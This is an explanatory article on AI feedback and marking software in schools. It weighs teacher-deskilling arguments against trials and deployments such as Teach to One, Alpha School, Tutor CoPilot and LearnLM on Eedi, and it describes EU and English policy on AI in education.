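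In a comment on the website of No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, a chemistry teacher wrote that they had learned from marking where students had misconceptions, and had used this to choose animations and diagrams for later lessons. The teacher thought that without such practice, teachers would become "data entry clerks".

Another teacher scanned 28 handwritten scripts in five minutes and then spent two hours discussing the assessment criteria with Claude. Claude pointed out that one student had improved a lot over the last two assignments, which the teacher had missed. The work took about as long as ordinary marking, but the teacher used the time to decide what good work looked like. These anecdotes come from people who chose to comment, but they suggest that how teachers use the software matters more than whether they have it.

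### Who decides what good work is

The claim that teachers lose control goes back to *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, a 1974 book by the American writer Harry Braverman. According to *The crisis in teachers' work*, Braverman argued that employers separate the design and planning of work from its execution. Managers take over the planning and divide the rest into simple tasks that lower-paid workers can do. This lowers wages and shifts control from workers to employers.

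Harry Braverman accepted that a smaller number of workers might gain skills, for instance by taking part in planning. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he considered it an oversimplification to say that all work becomes steadily simpler, though many readers have reduced his book to that prediction.

In the 1980s, education researchers applied the argument to schools, including Michael Apple in *Teachers and Texts* (1986). Apple and Susan Jungck later described how an American school district introduced lessons about computers. Most of the teachers had neither the time nor the training to plan these lessons, so the district gave them a ready-made unit with worksheets and recorded explanations. Apple and Jungck's chapter, reprinted in Bromley and Apple's *Education/Technology/Power*, takes its title from a teacher's remark, "You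 Don't Have to Be a Teacher to Teach This Unit".

These teachers could still plan lessons in their own subjects, but other people had planned this unit, and the teachers only had to deliver it. Many accepted it because they were busy, so no one had to force them to give up control.

Michael Apple connected deskilling to intensification, in which people have to fit more work into the same hours. Time freed from one task fills up with others, and teachers under this pressure rely more on materials that someone else has prepared. Intensification can therefore cause deskilling even when each new tool saves time.

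Marking software could produce the same sequence. Suppose a teacher spends four hours checking the software's comments on 120 essays, at two minutes each. If the school responds to the faster marking by asking her to check 240 essays in the same time, she has one minute for each, which is about enough to read half of a 500-word essay. She still knows how to judge an essay but doesn't have time to do it, so the software's judgement stands.

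How much control a teacher loses depends on who sets the criteria. If she writes the rubric and a program applies it, she still decides what to assess and hands over the scoring. This is almost the reverse of what Braverman feared, which was that workers would be left to carry out work planned by others. But in the Colleague AI pilot in Washington State, the platform could also draft the rubric, and some teachers saw it deduct points for things that weren't in the rubric.

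The default setting also affects how much control teachers keep. FeedbackWriter's comment box starts empty, so a teaching assistant has to choose each suggestion. If the box started full, the assistant would have to find a reason to delete a suggestion, and a tired assistant might leave it in. A school could weaken teachers' control further by requiring them to justify every departure from the software's score.

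Critics object that the deskilling argument treats workers as passive, when in practice they resist and adapt. They also question whether a theory about private firms that cut labour costs for profit applies to state schools. *The crisis in teachers' work* reports that some researchers looked at teachers' work in the 1980s and concluded that teachers were gaining skills and independence. The book defends the deskilling argument but accepts that earlier writers paid too little attention to how control works in schools.

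A recent Australian policy shows why the argument has come back. Stacey, Gavin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing teachers' workload or deskilling 'core' work?*, analysed a New South Wales programme that aimed to cut teachers' "low-value" administrative tasks by 20%. Beyond paperwork, the state planned to provide a central hub of teaching resources, because teachers spent so long finding and adapting materials, and schools would use a wider range of marking techniques to reduce marking time.

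Teachers in earlier research had asked for more time to plan lessons themselves, not for someone else to plan them. Stacey and colleagues suggest that faster marking might mean replacing written answers with ones that are quicker to grade. Teachers would then mark less but also see less of how their students think. The researchers analysed policy documents rather than classrooms, so they identify a risk but don't show that teachers became less skilled.

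The promise that handing off simple tasks will free teachers for higher-level work also predates marking software. Stacey and colleagues recall that in the 1990s Dean Ashenden, an Australian education commentator, recommended hiring more assistants for "low skill" work so that teachers could concentrate on high-level educational work. They say such a division can lead to a small number of highly trained, well-paid teachers and a much larger number of support staff, and cite the later reorganisation of school staff in the UK as an example.

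## Schools and tutoring services that rebuild the job around software

Most teachers who use feedback software do the same job as before with an added tool. A few organisations have started with the software and planned the adults' work around it. They have had to decide which parts of teaching to leave to people, and none has made quite the choice that advocates of automated feedback have in mind.

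### Teach to One

Teach to One, a maths programme for American middle schools, uses software to mark students' work and decide what each student learns next. It began in New York City in 2009 as School of One, and the non-profit New Classrooms later took it over.

In Teach to One, several classes, often about 90 students, share one large room with several teachers. *Final impact results from the i3 implementation of Teach to One* (Ready, Conn and colleagues, 2019) describes the routine. Screens direct each student to a first session, which lasts about half an hour and may be a teacher's lesson, group work or practice on a laptop. They then direct the student to a second session. The day ends with a short multiple-choice test called an exit ticket. The program compares the result with a map showing which of roughly 300 skills depend on which others, then assigns the student's work for the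 next day.

Daily exit tickets are a form of formative assessment, but they provide little diagnosis. A student who fails the one on expanding brackets might get another lesson on brackets or go back to an earlier skill. Unless the wrong options match particular errors, the result doesn't show a specific mistake, such as multiplying only the first term inside the brackets.

The programme did give teachers the small groups they wanted. In the first year at five schools in Elizabeth, New Jersey, the evaluators interviewed 16 teachers and 28 other staff. Ready, Conn and colleagues (2016) report in *Year-One Impact and Process Results from the i3 Implementation* that teachers liked the live lessons best and almost all supported the idea behind the programme.

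Teachers had less information to work with when they taught those groups, though. They received their teaching assignments for the next day between 5:30 and 8 in the evening, sometimes for a grade they had never taught. Most had less time to plan than before, and a majority thought it wasn't enough. Many found it hard to work out students' thinking from multiple-choice answers, and they missed reviewing written work. Because the groups kept changing, a teacher often couldn't follow up the next day with a student who had what one teacher called "80% of a concept". Many also found it harder to build relationships with students. Some staff who supported students with disabilities or students learning English felt "like a babysitter".

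These complaints come from the first year of a demanding programme, and teachers might have adapted later. Still, they show that small groups and automatic marking aren't enough for a teacher to diagnose students' difficulties if the teacher meets different students each day and sees little of their work.

The effect on test scores is unclear after several evaluations. Rockoff (2015), in *Evaluation Report on the School of One i3 Expansion*, describes a randomised trial in New York that began with eight schools. Two schools could fit the programme into only part of the building, one comparison school didn't cooperate with surveys and extra tests, and Hurricane Sandy forced students at another school to relocate. The estimated effect of a year in the programme on state test scores was −0.02 SD, with a standard error of about 0.10, so a moderate gain or loss is possible.

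Teachers in the programme thought much more highly of their maths curriculum than teachers in the comparison group did, except at the school that the hurricane damaged. In the first year, students in the programme thought less highly of theirs than students in the comparison group did. Teachers and students tended to believe that students learned most when they worked directly with a teacher.

In Elizabeth, Ready and colleagues compared score changes at the five schools with those at 16 similar schools in the district. They found no significant effect on state test scores in any of the three years. In the first year, students in the programme gained 0.28 SD less than the comparison students on a second test, which covered material from several grades. They fell behind only between autumn and winter, which suggests that they and their teachers needed time to adjust.

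State tests may be unfair to a programme like this, because it can send a seventh-grader back to fifth-grade work, and a student who catches up by two years may still do badly on a seventh-grade test. Some schools responded by limiting how far back the software could send students, or by switching everyone to grade-level work for several weeks before the test, so the five schools ran noticeably different versions of the programme. Education Week's *‘Teach to One’ Personalized-Learning Model Has No Effect on Students’ Math Scores* (2019) also describes a more favourable study, which found gains 23% larger than those of a national reference group but could not show that the programme caused them.

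### Alpha School

Alpha School, an American private school chain, leaves adults with even less of the academic work. Software teaches and tests students for two hours each morning, or longer if they miss their targets, as Randolph (2026) reports in *Alpha School’s AI teaching model is expanding. Does it work?*. In the afternoon, students attend workshops on topics such as coding and public speaking. Most campuses charge between $40,000 and $75,000 a year. Krudy and Miller (2026), in *Can AI Teach a Day’s Lessons in Two Hours?*, counted 46 schools in November 2026. The chain had about a dozen before that school year, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026).

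Instead of traditional teachers, Alpha employs "guides", who neither plan lessons nor grade homework. According to marketing materials quoted in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026), their job is to "make every student feel valued and motivated". Alpha therefore hands much more of the routine work to software than the advocates propose. But it also leaves diagnosis to the software, and uses the adults' time for motivation instead.

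Alpha School tells parents that its students learn twice as much as their peers in two hours of academic work a day. It has also claimed on its website that they can learn "up to 10 times faster" than in traditional schools. In *Alpha's Mid-Year Report Card Is In. Here's What the Data Actually Says*, the company describes how its principal gave the school's test results to two chatbots and asked how Alpha compared with elite private schools. Test results from Alpha alone can't show how the same students would have done elsewhere. Randolph reports that the company has not released the data behind its claims.

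The New York Times obtained some of that internal data in October 2026, and Arshad summarises it. Only 42% of students met the goal of learning twice as fast in both maths and reading. About half of students from kindergarten to eighth grade missed the maths goal, and about one in five missed the reading goal.

A student who learns 1.8 times as fast as usual would miss this goal, so the figures don't show that Alpha students learn little. The students do seem unusual, since only about a fifth of them scored at or below the national 50th percentile in maths in autumn 2025, compared with about half of a typical group. Of that fifth, 37% had met the goal by winter. Earlier years at Alpha may have put some students ahead, but families who can pay these fees differ from others in many ways, and nobody has run a trial that separates the school's effect from the families'.

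Results from publicly funded schools are much worse, according to an investigation by The Texas Tribune (2026) and ProPublica. Alpha's leaders predicted that after a year, 65% of students at an Arizona charter school would be proficient in English and 60% in maths. In preliminary state results, 28% were proficient in English and 10% in maths. In Texas, an Alpha leader told officials that 50% to 60% of students at a struggling charter school passed state exams after the school adopted the platform. According to state figures, the share who passed rose from 19% to 21%, while the share working at grade level fell from 10% to zero.

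The Texas school was already facing closure when Alpha arrived, and neither school had a proper comparison group, so the results can't show that the platform harmed students. But they contradict what the company predicted in Arizona and reported in Texas.

It's also unclear whether the model leaves as much time for other activities as Alpha promises. The company told Axios that the model reduces screen time and increases human interaction. But in a pilot at two public schools in Houston, students spent more time on the apps than planned, which left less time for everything else. Guides and parents at Alpha's own schools told Wired that students worked late into the night to meet their goals, though Alpha disputes Wired's reporting.

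The software collects evidence that a teacher could hardly gather by hand. Carl Hendrick, a learning scientist at Alpha, told Newsweek that it records whether a student paused or guessed, and combines this over weeks and months. A long pause before answering 52 − 38 may show that the student found it hard, but not that they reversed the columns. Hendrick told Scientific American that models might be trained on all of children's misconceptions "in five or 10 years".

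Guides may not notice when the software goes wrong. Former employees told 404 Media that Alpha's AI had produced faulty lesson plans, some of which did "more harm than good," according to internal documents. A teacher who marked the homework would probably spot a bad lesson from the errors it caused, but guides don't mark homework.

Kelly Miller, a physicist who co-wrote a trial of AI tutoring at Harvard, thinks Alpha's approach is better than what most schools offer. In the trial, the median student who used an AI tutor learned more than twice as much as the median student in an active-learning class. But Miller uses AI to cover basic material so that she can spend class time on more complex work. She asked Randolph "what's the point?" if there is no relationship between teacher and student.

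### Tutors who choose from suggested replies

Tutoring services make it easier to test how people and software share the work, because a tutor spends most of a session responding to one student's errors. Two randomised trials kept the tutor in the conversation, and each gave an LLM a different role.

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) of Stanford University tested a tool for tutors who teach maths by online chat. Students never see the tool, but when one makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to get three suggested replies. The tutor can send one, edit it, ask for another, or pick a different strategy from a list, such as asking the student to explain. The researchers designed the suggestions by having experienced teachers think aloud about how they respond to errors.

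The trial ran for seven weeks in spring 2024 in a poor district in the southern United States. The researchers randomly gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors, who taught 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6. Each session ended with a short test, which students had to pass before moving on.

| Students who passed the test at the end of a session | Tutor without the tool | Tutor with the tool |
|---|---|---|
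| All tutors | 62% | 66% |
| Less experienced tutors | 61% | 68% |
| Lower-rated tutors | 56% | 65% |

These figures measure the effect of having the button, whether or not the tutor pressed it. In sessions where tutors did use it, the researchers estimate a gain of 14 percentage points. Dividing 4 by 14 suggests that tutors used it in a little under 30% of sessions. The 14-point estimate assumes that the tool made no difference in the other sessions. If tutors remembered good questions from one session to the next, the true effect of pressing the button was smaller, and part of the gain came from what they had learned.

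Tutors with the tool asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often. Only about 3% of tutors' messages did this, and tutors sent an average of 58 messages per session, so the tool added about one such question every six sessions. That seems too few for better diagnosis to account for the whole gain. Clearer explanations or better hints probably helped too.

The gains may also be short-lived. Wang and colleagues found no significant improvement on end-of-year tests, but most students had sessions with tutors from both groups, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting one. Tutors still had to recognise when they needed help and choose a reply that fitted the student. Some found the suggestions "too smart" for children of that age and had to simplify them.

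### Tutors who approve the software's messages

In the second trial, the software drafted messages and tutors decided whether to send them. The software was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching, and the trial ran on Eedi, a British maths platform where students can chat with human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) covers seven weeks in five secondary schools, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 and 17 qualified teachers working as tutors.

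After each wrong answer, 91 students received a prewritten hint about the mistake. The other 74 chatted either with a tutor or with LearnLM under a tutor's supervision, chosen at random each time. Students in both groups then tried the question again.

| Students who answered correctly | Hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
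| Any later question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Chatting clearly worked better than a hint for correcting the mistake. The advantage of LearnLM over a tutor alone is less certain. It was 5.5 percentage points on the next topic, but the interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial measured only results within a sequence of short units. Because the same student could get LearnLM in one chat and a tutor in the next, the trial couldn't show the effect of months with either.

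The tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, often to remove an emoji. Their edits rarely corrected the maths. About 44% of the edits adjusted the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. Another 20% changed the tone, for example to greet a student the tutor had helped before.

A review found five factual errors, or about 0.1% of the 3,617 drafts. But the count appears to come from messages tutors edited, so it would leave out errors they approved without noticing.

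LearnLM also had a lot of help with diagnosis. Eedi writes its multiple-choice questions so that wrong answers reveal particular misconceptions, and the platform gave LearnLM an explanation of the misconception along with the student's answer. The model had to lead the student from a known error to the right method, but it didn't have to work out why a student might answer 26 to 52 − 38. This is a different skill from diagnosis, and it would be harder to use in history or literature, where errors are less distinct.

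Three of the five tutors whom the researchers interviewed described learning from the drafts. One had seen it as the tutor's job to identify the misconception, but began asking students what had made them think their answer was right. Critics of automated feedback would expect the opposite effect, but these tutors were experienced teachers who read every message, and nobody tested them afterwards without LearnLM.

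Fourteen of the 17 tutors said their favourite feature was being able to support several students at once, which suggests that saved time would go towards serving more students. The trial wasn't set up to measure how many more each tutor could handle, but a tutoring company would naturally use faster replies this way. More children would then get a tutor, but each might get less of the tutor's attention.

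### Why weaker tutors may gain most

Tutor CoPilot helped lower-rated tutors most, whereas in the Turkish trial of an AI assistant, the students who did worse were those of lower-performing teachers. What the tools produced may explain the difference. Tutor CoPilot offered a few replies to a specific mistake, based on what experienced teachers would do, and the tutor had to pick one while the student waited. The Turkish teachers could ask for a whole worksheet and hand it out without reading it. The trials also measured different outcomes, since the Tutor CoPilot trial tested students minutes later and the Turkish trial used exams after ten weeks.

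Few other studies can help settle the question. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched a Stanford collection of more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. None of the 20 tested effects on students in American schools, and very few tested effects on American teachers. The review left out tutoring systems that predate LLMs, so trials such as those of ASSISTments are not among the 20.

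Fesler and colleagues conclude that AI support can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Their review probably doesn't independently confirm the Tutor CoPilot result, because Susanna Loeb co-wrote both the review and the trial. The conclusion also concerns tutors who respond to one student at a time, and a new teacher with 30 students has less chance to stop and choose between three suggested replies.

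### What public rules ask of the teacher

The European Union's AI Act treats some educational software as high-risk, including systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even if the results only steer what a student learns next. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring as an example of high-risk use. A program like Teach to One could fall under this rule if it used AI as the Act defines it, while a simple answer key probably wouldn't. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can oversee their use and override the results. The Act also bans emotion recognition in schools, so a dashboard that inferred boredom from students' faces would generally be illegal.

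Changes to the law in 2026 delayed the high-risk rules for educational systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The rules should help keep a person in charge of important judgements, but they don't guarantee that this person has read the student's work or has enough time to disagree with the software.

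England relies more on guidance and trials. The Department for Education's guidance allows teachers to use generative AI but leaves them responsible for checking what it produces. In January 2026 the government announced £23 million to turn a trial of educational technology into a four-year programme, as Education Business reported in *£23 million investment to expand EdTech Testbeds pilot* (2026). More than 1,000 schools and colleges will take part, according to Schools Week.

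The Department for Education's *Expression of Interest* lists the pilot's three aims as reducing workload, improving learning and including more children with special educational needs. The larger programme will also look at pupils' results and teachers' workload. Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours* reports that the Bett survey found little sign so far of a shorter week for teachers.

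Neither the AI Act nor the testbed's stated aims specify what teachers should do with the time they save. That may be deliberate, since a government that wants to keep teachers in the job has good reason to let them go home earlier. But if the testbed measures only workload and results, it could show that both improved without showing whether teachers spent more time with individual students. To find that out, evaluators would need to ask the teachers, and preferably their students too, as researchers did in the Brazil trial.

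In Texas, scrutiny of who teaches can depend on which office reviews a school. The state's education board rejected Alpha's application to run a charter school in 2025. Officials in all six states whose decisions the Texas Tribune and ProPublica reviewed had worried about the role of teachers, and one in Utah feared that Alpha's staff might be more like "a life coach". A year later, most of Alpha's private campuses in Texas had joined a new voucher scheme, which pays for private schooling with public money. The office that runs the scheme checks a school's location, accreditation, years of operation and use of standardised tests, but not what its staff do.
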